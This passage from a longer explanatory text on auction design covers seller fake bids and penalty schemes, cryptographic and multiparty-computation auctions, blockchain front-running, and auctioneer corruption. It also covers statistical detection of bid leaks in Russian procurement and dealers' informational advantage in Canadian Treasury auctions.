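But the seller can submit fake bids in step 1 and decide in step 3 which to open. Suppose the seller commits to fake bids of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. After the real bidders open their bids, the seller opens the 0.65 and the 0.75 and leaves the other two unopened. The winner pays 0.75 instead of 0.60, and the two unopened commitments could have come from bidders who lost their connection.

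In a first-price auction, bidders can exploit the same loophole. A bidder could commit to bids of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 under three names, wait for a rival to open a bid of 0.30, and then open only the 0.35. This gives them back most of the advantage of seeing the rival's bid early.

The rules must specify what happens when a bidder doesn't open a commitment. As Ferreira and Weinberg point out, if the auction stopped, anyone could sabotage it by committing to a bid and never opening it. Restarting it would be worse, because the seller would have learned the bids of everyone who opened theirs.

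### A penalty for every unopened bid

Ferreira and Weinberg's solution is to ignore unopened bids but charge a penalty for each one. The penalty goes to the winner, because if it went to the seller, hiding a fake bid would cost the seller nothing. With a penalty of 0.5, the seller in the example would have to pay 1.00 for hiding two bids and would receive a price of only 0.75. Opening all four would avoid the penalty, but then a fake bid would win and the item would go unsold.

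An example with one real buyer shows how large the penalty must be. The buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the reserve is 0.5, so an honest seller earns 0.25 on average. A dishonest seller adds a fake bid of 0.6 and hides it if the buyer's value turns out to be between 0.5 and 0.6.

| | Seller receives if value is 0.6 or more (40%) | Seller receives if value is 0.5 to 0.6 (10%) | Average revenue |
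|---|---|---|---|
| **No fake bid** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| **Fake bid, no penalty** | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| **Fake bid, penalty of 0.3** | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| **Fake bid, penalty of 0.5** | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 |

More generally, with a penalty of f, a fake bid of 0.5 + d changes average revenue by d(0.5 − f) − d². If f is below 0.5, the change is positive for a small enough d, so the penalty has to be at least as large as the reserve.

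Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a penalty equal to the optimal reserve is enough whenever the distribution of values has a monotone hazard rate, meaning that f(v)/(1 − F(v)) never falls as v rises. The uniform, normal and exponential distributions meet this condition, which rules out distributions where very high values are more common than under an exponential distribution.

In *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, Ganesh and Zhang (2025) give a short proof that fake bids don't raise the seller's expected revenue when values have a monotone hazard rate and the penalty for hiding a bid equals the reserve r. If the bidder's value v is above every fake bid, hiding one can only lower the price, so the fakes act as a reserve chosen in advance, which can't beat the optimal reserve already in place. If a fake bid is higher than v, the seller has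 to hide it to make the sale and receives at most v − r after the penalty. With a monotone hazard rate, v − r is never more than the bidder's virtual value, so on average the seller earns no more than in the optimal auction. Ganesh and Zhang also show that no smaller penalty works for every distribution with a monotone hazard rate. For example, if values are exponential with mean 1, the reserve is 1 and any lower penalty makes some fake bid profitable.

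The penalty may have to be much larger if very high values are more common. For example, if there are two bidders and the chance that a value exceeds x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1, Ferreira and Weinberg's formula gives a penalty of 6,400 times the reserve. Even that penalty only guarantees that an honest seller earns at least 99% of what a cheating seller could.

If the chance that a buyer's value is at least x is 1/x, no penalty deters fake bids. An honest seller facing one buyer earns 1 on average, whatever the price. A seller who plants ten fake bids, each a hundred times the one before, can earn at least 9.8 on average after penalties. The buyer's value rarely reaches even the lowest fake bid, so the seller rarely has to hide any bids. When the value does reach it, the buyer pays a very high price.

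This last distribution has an infinite average, which no real item's value has. When values have a known maximum, a penalty just above it always works, because hiding a bid then costs more than any sale could bring in. Honest bidders get their deposits back, but they must tie up the money and risk losing it if their connection fails.

### How this gets round the trilemma

According to the trilemma, the ascending auction is the only optimal auction that is both strategy-proof and credible. Ferreira and Weinberg's auction is optimal and needs only two rounds, but it is strategy-proof and credible only in weaker senses.

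Akbarpour and Li's definition of credibility covers every deviation that bidders couldn't detect, including those that would take an infeasible amount of computing. Suppose a single buyer's value is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the penalty is 1, and the seller commits to a fake bid of 2. If the buyer's value is 2, the seller opens the fake bid and receives 2. If it is 1, the seller receives nothing, whether they open the fake bid or hide it and pay the penalty. The seller earns 1 on average, the same as an honest seller. But a seller with unlimited computing power could find a random number that opens the same commitment as a bid of 1, and would earn 1.50 on average. The auction is therefore not credible in the original sense. Ferreira and Weinberg call it computationally credible, meaning that no safe deviation is profitable unless the seller can break the cryptography.

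They also use "strategyproof" in a weaker sense than Akbarpour and Li. Truthful bidding is best whatever the other bidders' values are, provided they follow the rules and open their bids. Truthful bidding is therefore an ex-post equilibrium, but it isn't best against every strategy. For example, a rival could commit to an enormous bid and open it unless you had sent one particular commitment. You would then do best to send that commitment, whatever your value.

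The auction requires three assumptions beyond Akbarpour and Li's: the seller has limited computing power, the rules can enforce a penalty, and the distribution of bidders' values has a monotone hazard rate.

### Growing deposits and public messages

Later designs relax the assumption about values. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg, 2022) combines commitments with an ascending price. Bidders commit to their bids at the start and must increase their deposits as the price rises. Once at most one bidder is left, everyone reveals their bid, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or the reserve.

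Suppose the price starts at 1 and doubles each round, the real bidder's value is 10, and the seller has planted a fake bid of 50. The real bidder quits when the price reaches 16. By then the seller has deposited 16 for the fake bid, so hiding it would cost more than the 10 the sale could bring in. The seller could have withdrawn the fake bid earlier at a smaller loss, but only before learning how high the real bidder would go.

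This works for any distribution with a finite optimal reserve, as long as all the bidders' values are drawn from it independently. It is also much faster than an ordinary ascending auction. Raising the price from $100 to $10,000 takes 9,900 rounds in steps of $1, but only seven if the price doubles each round. The opened bids determine the final price, so the large steps don't make it less exact.

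*Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2023) keeps the two rounds but has everyone post their messages publicly, such as on a blockchain. When all messages instead pass through the seller, the seller can tell bidder A that bidding has closed, have A open their bid, and only then send B a commitment to a fake bid based on it. A and B each think they followed the same timetable. The seller is in effect setting a false reserve for B, like the seller who calls bidders one at a time. With public posting, the seller has to commit to every fake bid before anyone opens a bid.

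Public messages allow much smaller deposits when high values are common. Let α be the slowest rate at which the virtual value rises with v. For α between 0 and 1, Chitra and colleagues show that a deposit of

r × (n/α)^((1−α)/α) × (1/(1−α))^(1/α)

is enough for n bidders. When the chance of a value above x is 1/x², α is 1/2 and the deposit is 8n times the reserve. With two bidders that is 16 times, compared with 6,400 for private messages, and the seller can't gain anything by cheating.

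| | Messages | Rounds | Deposit | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ferreira and Weinberg** | Private | 2 | Optimal reserve | Monotone hazard rate |
| **Essaidi and colleagues** | Private | Several | Rises with the price | Any with a finite optimal reserve |
| **Chitra and colleagues** | Public | 2 | Rises with the number of bidders | α above 0 |

Ganesh and Zhang extend the public designs to sales of several items, where the seller has more ways to cheat. A seller with three identical units could announce four and use a fake bid to win one back. Ganesh and Zhang prove that the same deposits still work if the limits on who can win together form a structure called a matroid, as when each bidder wants one of k identical units. For limits without this structure, no deposit works for every distribution with a monotone hazard rate. A regulator choosing between one national license and two regional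 ones would face this problem. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén et al., 2026) applies the approach to service markets by publishing enough of the messages for any participant to recompute the result.

### Computing the result without opening the bids

In a commit-and-reveal auction, the losers eventually have to open their bids, which tells everyone what they were willing to pay. Secure multiparty computation avoids this by having several parties jointly calculate the result from encrypted bids, without any single party seeing a bid.

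Danish farmers used secure multiparty computation to trade sugar-beet contracts in January 2008. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes this as the technique's first large-scale practical application. The contracts gave farmers the right to deliver beets to Danisco, Denmark's only sugar-beet processor. After the EU cut its support for sugar-beet production, the industry needed a national market to move contracts to the farms where production paid best. Each farmer stated how much they would buy or sell at each possible price, and the auction had to find the price at which supply matched demand.

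Finding an auctioneer was difficult. The bids revealed how productive each farm was, and Danisco could have used that information when renegotiating its contracts with the farmers. Danisco wouldn't leave the auction to others because it administered the contracts, and some of them secured farmers' debts to it. Hiring a consultancy would have been expensive. Danisco, the growers' association and a research project therefore acted jointly as the auctioneer.

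The method relied on splitting each number into shares. Suppose a farmer wants 100 tons. The farmer's computer draws a line that starts at 100 and has a random slope, say 37, and gives each of the three parties one of the next three points: 137, 174 and 211. No one can tell from one point where the line starts, but anyone with two can work it out. (The real system uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives no clue to the farmer's number.) If another farmer wants 50 tons and the slope is −20, the shares are 30, 10 and −10. Each party adds its own two shares, giving 167, 184 and 201. These lie on a line that starts at 150, the total demand, which the parties have found without seeing either farmer's number.

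The parties found the price by comparing total supply and demand at the middle of the price range, then at the middle of the half that contained the price, and so on. With 4,000 possible prices, this took about 12 comparisons. There were 1,229 bidders, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas* puts the computing time at about thirty minutes. In a survey, 78% of the farmers who responded agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential.

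Bogetoft and colleagues considered but rejected a simpler system, in which one party would shuffle the encrypted bids and another would decrypt them. This would have hidden the farmers' names but shown the second party how much farmers would trade at every price, and that information is valuable to a company with no competitors. They also rejected a secure hardware device, because it would hold all the bids and somebody would have to install and maintain it.

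Secure computation also removes the seller's choice of which fake bids to open. In a second-price auction run this way, the seller would have to submit a fake bid without seeing the other bids and couldn't withdraw it, so the fake bid would work only as a reserve price.

The security depends on who does the computing. In the Danish auction, any two of the three parties could have pooled their shares and read every bid, and the system assumed that all three would follow the protocol. Trusting them was reasonable because they were organizations with opposing interests. Trusting the bidders to do the computing would be less reasonable, because many secure protocols need an honest majority and, as Ferreira and Weinberg note, an online seller can create thousands of fake bidders.

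### Pending orders on public blockchains

On a public blockchain, orders usually wait in a public pool until one computer, the proposer, decides which to include in the next block and in what order. Anyone who reads a pending order can try to get their own in first, which is called front-running. The public pool is therefore a leak in the sense used here, and the proposer can also delay or exclude orders.

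In a sandwich attack, a trader buys just before someone else's purchase and sells just after it. Suppose an automated exchange holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000, and sets its prices so that the product of the two amounts stays the same. A customer who spends $100 would normally get 90.9 tokens. An attacker who sees the order coming spends $100 first and gets 90.9 tokens. The customer then gets only 75.8, and the attacker sells the 90.9 tokens for $118. Before fees, the attacker has made $18 and the customer has received 17% fewer tokens.

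In a blockchain auction, the block proposer can read a pending bid and outbid it, or leave out every rival bid and win for almost nothing. Commitments stop the proposer from reading bids but not from excluding them. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* also points out that a bid's arrival time or existence can reveal information. If prices are moving, the arrival time may indicate the amount, and someone who knows that nobody else has bid can bid very little.

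The paper's design hides all of this until the deadline. Bidders make a single deposit, which lets them join any number of auctions. They lose it if they fail to open a bid. For each auction, they anonymously send a commitment to a committee that certifies when it arrived. They then open their bids to a second committee, which must include every bid with a valid certificate. Only the winning bid goes on the blockchain, so losers pay no fees. Bidders can generate the necessary proofs in a fraction of a second. The design works if most of the first committee and at least one member of the second are honest.

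*Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains* (2025) describes another system, Riggs, in which others can force a commitment open after a delay if the bidder won't open it. Each bid uses about 2.5 million units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation, more than a hundred times as much as a simple payment.

For ordinary trades, the usual cryptographic defense is to encrypt orders, fix their sequence and only then decrypt them. *SoK* (2026) describes FairBlock, a system in which users encrypt each order for a particular block and attach a commitment to its contents. The computers that run the blockchain therefore sequence the orders without being able to read them.

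Encrypted pools are already in use, but they depend on the people who hold the decryption keys, who can sell early access to the orders. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) shows that the value of such a deal depends on how long the leaked keys keep working. In Shutter, one of the deployed systems, enough leaked key shares would expose every batch of orders until the holders generate new keys. If each share works for only one batch, a buyer has to pay again for each batch.

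Encryption also doesn't protect against attacks that work without seeing someone else's order. *Reveal, Correct, Then Pay* (2026) finds that hiding orders can make some of these attacks worse.

Users can instead send their orders privately to a firm that promises not to exploit them. The firm can still read the orders, so users have to trust it, just as bidders have to trust the auctioneer in an ordinary sealed-bid auction. That trust can be misplaced. *No Place to Hide* (2026) analyzes sandwich attacks on protected orders.

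### Bidders who give away their own bids

Cryptography can't stop a bidder from telling someone else what they bid. The Danish system protected bids once they left a farmer's computer, but a farmer could still tell a neighbor the figure, or an employee could sell it.

Commitments can make such disclosures more useful because the recipient can check them. Without a commitment, a bidder who claims to have bid 1.00 may be bluffing. A bidder who has already sent one can prove their bid to a rival by privately showing them how to open it. In a second-price auction, a rival who learns that they can't win may bid zero, as some of Fischer and colleagues' participants did, and let the winner pay only the reserve.

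A cartel's chosen winner can use the same check on the other members before bidding, so a member who wants to cheat the cartel would have to submit a second bid under another name.

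## When the auctioneer takes bribes, and how leaks show in bidding records

Most sealed-bid sales don't use cryptography, so somebody opens the envelopes and can read every bid. This person is often an official or hired agent who works for the seller but doesn't receive the sale price. A bribe that is small compared with the seller's loss can therefore tempt them.

*Auctions and Corruption* (Lengwiler and Wolfstetter, 2000) describes an early case from 1797, when Goethe wanted to find out what an epic poem of his was worth to the publisher Vieweg. He gave his lawyer, Böttiger, a sealed note stating the lowest price he would accept, and asked Vieweg for an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the figure in the note, Vieweg would get the poem and pay only that figure, so he had no reason to offer less than the poem was worth to him. But Böttiger opened the note and told Vieweg the figure,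 and Vieweg offered exactly that. Goethe got his price but didn't learn what the poem was worth to Vieweg. In 1996, Singapore barred Siemens from public contracts for five years after finding that it had bribed the head of a state utility for information about rival bids.

### Selling the winner a lower price

In Lengwiler and Wolfstetter's model, an agent runs a first-price auction. Once all the bids are in, the agent shows the highest bidder the second-highest bid and lets them lower their own to match it, in return for a share of the saving.

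Suppose there are two bidders with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent takes half of what the winner saves, and nobody gets caught. A winner who bid 0.50 against a rival's 0.30 pays the seller 0.30 and the agent 0.10, for a total of 0.40. With the same bids, the winner would also pay 0.40 on average in a second-price auction where the seller charges the winner's full bid half the time, so Porter and Shoham's formula for that auction applies here. If the agent's share is a, a bidder with value v bids v/(1 + a), which is two-thirds of v when a is 1/2.

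The table shows the result for values of 0.8 and 0.3, and the average over all values.

| | Honest auction | Agent takes half the saving |
|---|---|---|
| **Bids** | 0.40 and 0.15 | 0.53 and 0.20 |
| **Seller receives** | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **Agent receives** | 0 | 0.17 |
| **Seller's average revenue** | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| **Agent's average bribe** | 0 | 0.11 |

The winner in this example pays slightly less than in an honest auction, but on average bidders gain nothing. They bid more because they expect a discount if they win, and the higher bids cancel the gain. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter show that this follows from revenue equivalence, since the item still goes to the bidder who values it most. The bribes therefore come entirely out of the seller's revenue. With uniform values, the seller loses the same fraction of revenue as an honest second-price seller whom bidders expect to cheat with probability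 a, so the loss again shrinks as more bidders join.

The risk of punishment can prevent the deal even if detection is far from certain. Suppose the penalties for the agent and the winner are together equivalent to a loss of 2, which is twice the highest possible value. Two honest bids can differ by at most 0.5. If the chance of detection is 20%, the largest expected saving is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the expected penalty is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the deal is never profitable.

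If the chance of detection is only 10%, the seller can compensate by giving the agent a share of the price, which Lengwiler and Wolfstetter's formula puts at 50%. The agent would pay the seller a flat fee of 1/6 in advance, half the expected revenue, so the contract costs the seller nothing on average. They note that Sotheby's took between 12% and 37% of what buyers paid, but leave open whether this was meant to prevent corruption. An auction house can work on such terms more easily than a salaried official, because the official would have to buy a stake in every sale.

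### When the wrong bidder wins

The agent can also approach the runner-up and let them raise their bid to match the highest one. In *Bid Rigging* (Lengwiler and Wolfstetter, 2005), the agent looks at the bids and offers whichever deal creates more profit to share.

Suppose both bidders still bid two-thirds of their values. If the values are 0.8 and 0.3, the bids are 0.53 and 0.20. Lowering the higher bid to match the lower one saves the higher bidder 0.33, while the lower bidder wouldn't want the item at 0.53, so the agent sells the higher bidder a price cut. If the values are 0.8 and 0.7, the bids are 0.53 and 0.47. Lowering the higher bid saves only 0.07, but the lower bidder would gain 0.17 by buying at 0.53. The agent therefore lets the lower bidder match the higher bid, and the item goes to the bidder who values it less. The agent doesn't see the values but can work out the lower bidder's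 value from their bid.

With these bids, matching is the better deal when the lower value is more than 80% of the higher one, which happens in one sale in five. But bidders who expect such deals would no longer bid two-thirds of their values, because someone who narrowly loses may still get to buy the item. No general formula exists for the new bids, so Lengwiler and Wolfstetter calculate them numerically. The table gives their results for uniform values.

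| Bidders | Seller's loss if the agent takes 20% | Seller's loss if the agent takes 40% | Total value lost if the agent takes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.9% | 40.1% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 21.8% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 5.4% | 0.4% |

(For two bidders, the 40% columns use a share of 39%, the largest for which they found a solution.)

The loss in total value is small because the wrong bidder wins only when the two values are close. Most of the seller's loss goes to the agent. Bidders also gain a little on average, which they don't in the model where the agent can only sell price cuts. With two bidders and an agent who takes 39%, the seller loses 0.134, the agent gains 0.095 and the bidders together gain about 0.020. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter conclude that this kind of corruption is hard to fight because both the agent and the bidders benefit from it.

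Leniency rules, which spare an informer from punishment, work against bid matching but not against price cuts. Under the US rules considered here, a bidder who reports a deal must compensate the seller, and the agent who started the deal isn't eligible for leniency. A winner who bribed the agent for a price cut would have to pay their original bid, so they gain nothing by reporting. A runner-up who bribed the agent to let them match the top bid has already paid the seller in full, and may recover some of the bribe by reporting.

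### The same agent in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, the agent and the winner can't lower the price by themselves, because the runner-up's bid sets it. They need the runner-up to withdraw that bid in return for a share of the saving, and the price then falls to the third-highest bid.

Suppose the agent and the two highest bidders split the saving equally, and values are uniformly distributed. Bidders then bid above their values, because a higher losing bid earns a larger bribe. By Lengwiler and Wolfstetter's formula, each bids v + (1 − v)/4. With values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the bids are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.475. The seller receives 0.475 instead of 0.60, and the three share a saving of 0.70 − 0.475 = 0.225. The item still goes to the bidder who values it most. The agent never lets the runner-up match the top bid, because the runner-up would then have to pay more than the item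 is worth to them.

With three bidders, the seller loses an average of 12.5% of revenue to the second-price scheme. The loss is 14.3% in a first-price auction where the agent also takes a third of the saving but can only sell price cuts. The second-price scheme needs an extra accomplice. For this reason, Lengwiler and Wolfstetter recommend a second-price auction in their earlier paper if an open auction, where nobody can secretly revise a bid, isn't possible. Their advice is risky with only two bidders. There is no third bid, so if the runner-up withdraws, the winner pays only the reserve price, or nothing if the seller hasn't set one.

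### The last bidder wins too often

If the agent tells a favored firm the other bids before the deadline, the firm can wait until they have all arrived and then bid slightly better than the best one, without having to revise an earlier bid. Auditors who know when each bid came in can look for this pattern.

Russian public bodies make small purchases, such as office supplies and street cleaning, through sealed first-price auctions called requests for quotations. The lowest bid wins, and the reserve price cannot exceed 500,000 roubles, or about $8,800 at the 2018 exchange rate. The public record shows each bid's amount and arrival time. On a Russian procurement forum, one firm complained that it had come second 60 times in a row, each time losing by less than 0.5% of the reserve price to the same firm, which always bid last.

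Andreyanov, Davidson and Korovkin (2019), in *Detecting Auctioneer Corruption*, turn this pattern into a statistical test, using records of 4.3 million auctions from 2011 to 2016. Korovkin's thesis, *Essays on Firms and Institutions* (2018), explains that if there are three bidders and the time of a bid is unrelated to its amount, the last bidder should win a third of the time. In the Russian data, the last bidder won 39.7% of the time and each of the others won 30.1%.

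To turn this into an estimate, they assume that after a leak the favored firm always bids last and wins. If a share s of auctions have a leak, the last bidder wins with probability

s + (1 − s)/3.

This equals 0.397 when s is 0.096, so the estimate is that 9.6% of three-bidder auctions had a leak.

A second measure compares when winning and losing bids arrive. For example, if 10% of losing bids and 20% of winning bids came in the last hour, the estimated share would be (0.20 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 11%. In the actual data, the estimate is 10.8%.

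Other patterns in the data fit a leak. When all the bids arrived in the last hour, the last bidder was 15 percentage points more likely to win than the others. When they all arrived at least five hours before the deadline, the difference was only 2 points. Winners bid noticeably later than runners-up, while the second, third and fourth-best bidders bid at very similar times.

Andreyanov and colleagues put the total price of the affected contracts at $1.2 billion over the six years, which is not the amount that leaks added to the price. Much of the figure is extrapolated. It covers 383,000 contracts, or 10.8% of about 3.5 million auctions, but only 841,552 auctions had the three valid bids that the main analysis requires.

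To estimate how leaks affect prices, Korovkin compares what different public bodies pay, adjusting for the type of purchase, the region, the date and the bidder. A body with an estimated leak rate of 25% pays 7.1% more than one with no leaks. Among bodies with a positive estimated leak rate, the average rate is 10.3%, and ending leaks would lower their prices by 2.9%. These figures already account for any tendency of honest firms to bid more aggressively when they suspect a favored rival. They show cause and effect only if the bodies don't differ in some other way that also raises prices.

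### Honest firms may also bid late

The test assumes that without corruption, the time of a bid is unrelated to its amount. Ivanov and Nesterov suggest this may not hold, because a firm that fears a leak can protect itself by bidding just before the deadline, and firms with low costs have the most to lose from one.

Suppose the reserve price is 1 and two firms with uniformly distributed costs compete honestly. A firm with a cost of 0.2 expects to earn 0.32, and one with a cost of 0.6 expects to earn 0.08. If waiting until the last minute reduces the chance of a leak by 10 percentage points, it is worth 0.032 to the low-cost firm and 0.008 to the high-cost firm. If waiting costs 0.02 in staff time and the risk of missing the deadline, only the low-cost firm waits. That firm also bids lower, so late bids win more often even if no official leaks anything.

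Andreyanov and colleagues looked for the same pattern among bids that a successful leak couldn't have affected, and found only a small effect in the opposite direction. Ivanov and Nesterov (2019) argue in *Identifying Bid Leakage in Procurement Auctions* that this check left out winning bids only if they had arrived last. The last bids that remained were therefore all losing ones, which would hide a link between bidding late and bidding low. When Ivanov and Nesterov removed every winning bid, the lower remaining bids tended to arrive later.

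Their own method treats losing bids as honest and winning bids as a mixture of honest and tainted ones. They train a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups, to tell winners from runners-up. The classifier uses the bid's timing, whether it came last, its margin over the next-best bid and whether the firm had dealt with the public body before.

Suppose 5% of losing bids and 20% of winning bids arrive last, within an hour of the deadline, and lose or win by a narrow margin. If honest winners behave like losers, honest firms can account for at most 5 of those 20 percentage points, so at least three-quarters of the winning bids with this pattern are suspicious.

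Honest winners may bid later than honest losers, so Ivanov and Nesterov estimate the normal difference between a winner and a runner-up and subtract it. They delete the winner of each auction, then treat the second-best bidder as the winner and the third-best as the runner-up. A successful leak can't explain any difference between those two, so they treat it as normal. The method assumes that in honest auctions the best and second-best bidders differ as much as the second- and third-best do, which they call parity. The correction lowers their estimate by about a third.

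Parity is a weaker assumption than independence between time and amount, but it may not hold exactly either. A test comparing the second- and third-best bidders with the third- and fourth-best found a small difference, but one that large would arise by chance only 0.6% of the time.

### From 16% to 9%

Ivanov and Nesterov studied Russian auctions from 2014 to 2018. In the early version of their paper, they estimated that 16% of the auctions had a leak. In a 2020 revision, *Stealed-bid Auctions*, they estimated about 9%.

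One difference is that the 16% is for auctions with two or more bidders and the 9% is for those with three or more, as Goryunova, Baklanov and Ianovski (2021) explain in *Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning*. The early version also reports that leaks are considerably more common when there are only two bidders.

But the sample can't explain the whole drop. The revised version estimates two-bidder auctions separately by matching each winner with the most similar winner in a larger auction, and it finds leaks in 10% to 11% of them. Combining the two groups would give about 10%, not 16%, so much of the drop must come from changes in the method.

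Two-bidder auctions are difficult for this method because the runner-up has no next-best bid to calculate a margin from. Ivanov and Nesterov warn in the revision that using the reserve price instead would let the classifier identify runners-up for reasons unrelated to leaks. The lower figure is better, but the change shows how much such estimates depend on technical choices.

The revised version also estimates that leaks raised total spending by 1.5% across all auctions, including honest ones. In an affected auction, the final price was higher by about 10% of the reserve price. Again, this is a correlation. An auction with little competition might have both a high price and a pattern that looks like a leak.

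The method gives much less information about individual auctions than about the total. An estimated 9% of auctions had leaks, but only about 1.5% had a leak probability above one-half. Most of the estimated leaks are therefore spread over auctions that were each probably honest. Ivanov and Nesterov also had no set of proven cases to check the classifier against.

Collusion between bidders can look similar to a leak. If a cartel has chosen a winner, that firm may bid last so that no other member can undercut it. Ivanov and Nesterov point out that the firm wouldn't need to wait until just before the deadline or know the official. In a separate chapter, Korovkin treats bids that arrive together as a sign of collusion and estimates that 8% to 23% of winners and runners-up coordinated their bids. He excludes auctions with bids less than 15 minutes apart from the timing comparison for leaks.

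None of these tests works when only one firm bids, which happened in 48% of the auctions that Goryunova and colleagues studied. Using a similar classifier, they find that at least 54% of single-bidder auctions differ from competitive ones. But a local monopolist that knows it has no competition would also bid the full reserve price, so a single bid is only weak evidence of corruption.

### When there are no arrival times

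Many authorities record the amounts of bids but not when they arrived, though they can still look for signs of corruption in the gaps between bids. If firms' costs are uniformly distributed and they bid honestly, the average gap between the best and second-best bids is the same as between the second- and third-best. When a favored firm just beats the best honest bid, the first gap shrinks and the second doesn't. Korovkin describes a measure of corruption for data without arrival times that uses only differences between bids. He also cites Ingraham (2005), who documented corruption in auctions for school construction in New York City.

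The margin between the best two bids can also reveal the deals in Lengwiler and Wolfstetter's models of the first-price auction. When the winner revises a bid after the deadline, the best two bids end up almost equal, but a timing test may miss the revision because the record may still show an ordinary arrival time.

A narrow margin can also be innocent, since firms that buy the same fuel from the same wholesaler will make similar bids. Depending on how costs are distributed, the two gaps can differ without any leak, so auditors should compare purchases of the same kind. A careful cheat may also avoid winning by a suspiciously small amount. In the Russian data, the estimated probability of a leak rises as the margin narrows, but only down to 0.2% of the reserve price.

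### What an auditor should keep and check

An auditor needs records that the person running the auction can't change:

- Every bid, including losing, rejected and withdrawn ones, with an arrival time set by a computer. Firms on the Russian forum suspected that a favored bidder could hand in an envelope even after the deadline.
- A cryptographic commitment to each bid, published when it arrives, so that anyone can detect a later change.
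- A log of who opened each bid and when.
- The reserve price, the officials involved and each firm's earlier dealings with them.

The next table lists checks to run on these records, for each public body and each firm that wins often.

| Check | Possible sign of a leak | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **How often the last of n bidders wins** | Clearly more than 1/n of the time | Low-cost firms wait because they fear leaks, or a cartel's chosen winner bids last |
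| **The same check with winners removed** | The pattern disappears | If the pattern remains, strong firms probably bid late anyway |
| **Winning margin compared with the next gap** | Much smaller | Similar costs, or collusion |
| **Where a firm's late wins occur** | Mostly with one official | The firm specializes in what that office buys |

A single office may not have held enough auctions for a clear result. In 30 honest auctions with three bidders each, the last bidder wins 10 times on average. An auditor who suspected any office where the last bidder won 15 or more times would wrongly suspect about 43 of every 1,000 honest offices. In an office that leaked bids in a tenth of its auctions, the last bidder would average only 12 wins, so the check would usually miss it. If the office leaked bids in half of its auctions, the average would be 20 wins, which an honest office would reach in only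 about one in 5,000 sets of 30 auctions.

The statistics are therefore most useful for choosing where to investigate. Investigators can then check the log to see whether anyone opened the losing bids before the winning one arrived.

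## Judging two real markets: Canadian Treasury auctions and Google's ad exchange

Auditors of the Russian purchases had to infer from the records that somebody had seen a bid early. In Canadian Treasury auctions and on Google's ad exchange, early access to bids is undisputed because it was part of how each market worked. It is harder to determine what the party who saw the bids could still change, and how much that was worth.

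### Dealers who see their customers' bids

The Canadian government borrows money by auctioning bonds and Treasury bills (short-term debts that pay a fixed amount when they fall due). Some investors have to bid through a dealer, typically a bank that has committed to bid in the auctions regularly. Dealers also bid for themselves.

A dealer therefore sees its own customers' bids, but not those of other dealers or their customers, and it can replace its own bid until the deadline. Dealers often enter their own bids seconds after entering a customer's.

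The bill auctions use a first-price format for many units. The government accepts the highest prices until it has sold the whole issue, and each winner pays what they bid. The lowest accepted price is the cutoff. Anyone who bids above it pays more than necessary, and anyone who bids below it gets nothing, so information that helps predict the cutoff is worth money.

### Learning about rivals and learning about the bill

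*Valuing Dealers' Informational Advantage* (Hortaçsu and Kastl, 2012) separates two things a dealer can learn from a customer's bid. The dealer learns about the competition, since a large order at a high price leaves fewer bills for everyone else. The dealer may also be able to better estimate what the bill will be worth after the auction, if the customer has a better forecast of interest rates.

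The difference matters for choosing a format. Under a strategy-proof rule, a dealer who learned only about the competition would have no use for the information. But a dealer who learned about the bill's value would want to change their bid under any price rule. (Charging every winner the cutoff price would not be strategy-proof, because someone who wants several units can gain by bidding less for the last ones and so lowering the price of them all.)

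The two kinds of learning are hard to tell apart, because a strong customer order can make the dealer bid more in either case. To separate them, Hortaçsu and Kastl infer the dealer's value from its bids.

Suppose a dealer wants one block of bills. Prices are in dollars above some base price, per $1 million of bills. The block is worth 18 to the dealer, who thinks the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. A bid of b wins with probability b/20, so the expected profit is

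(18 − b) × b/20,

which is highest at b = 9. Then a large customer order arrives, and the dealer realizes that the cutoff will be between 10 and 20. The expected profit is now

(18 − b) × (b − 10)/10,

and the best bid is 14.

An economist who knows both bids, and the odds the dealer faced each time, can work out the dealer's value. Before the order, the dealer's best bid is half their value, so a bid of 9 implies a value of 18. After the order, the best bid is halfway between 10 and their value, so a bid of 14 also implies 18. The dealer has changed only their view of the competition. If they had raised the bid to 15, the implied value would have been 20, which would mean they had also learned something about the bill from the order.

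Real dealers submit a list of prices with a quantity at each. Suppose b₁ is one of these prices and b₂ is the next one down. The value v of the last unit the dealer asks for at b₁ is then

v = b₁ + (b₁ − b₂) × P(cutoff ≤ b₂) / P(b₂ < cutoff < b₁).

The formula comes from asking whether the dealer should move one more unit from the lower price, b₂, to the higher price, b₁. If the cutoff lands between the two prices, the move wins a unit the dealer would otherwise have missed, for a profit of v − b₁. If the cutoff is at or below b₂, the dealer would have won the unit anyway and now pays b₁ − b₂ more for it. At the best bid, the expected gain equals the expected cost. For example, if the prices are 20 and 15, the cutoff might have a 50% chance of being 15 or less and a 25% chance of being between the two. The unit is then worth 20 + 5 × (0.50/0.25) = 30.

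Hortaçsu and Kastl estimate the probabilities by repeatedly drawing sets of rival bids from the auction records, which simulates the competition a dealer could have expected. The records cover three-month and twelve-month bills. They include bids that a dealer entered before a customer's order arrived and then replaced, so each replacement gives two estimates of the same dealer's value. If dealers have private values, the two estimates should match except for statistical error.

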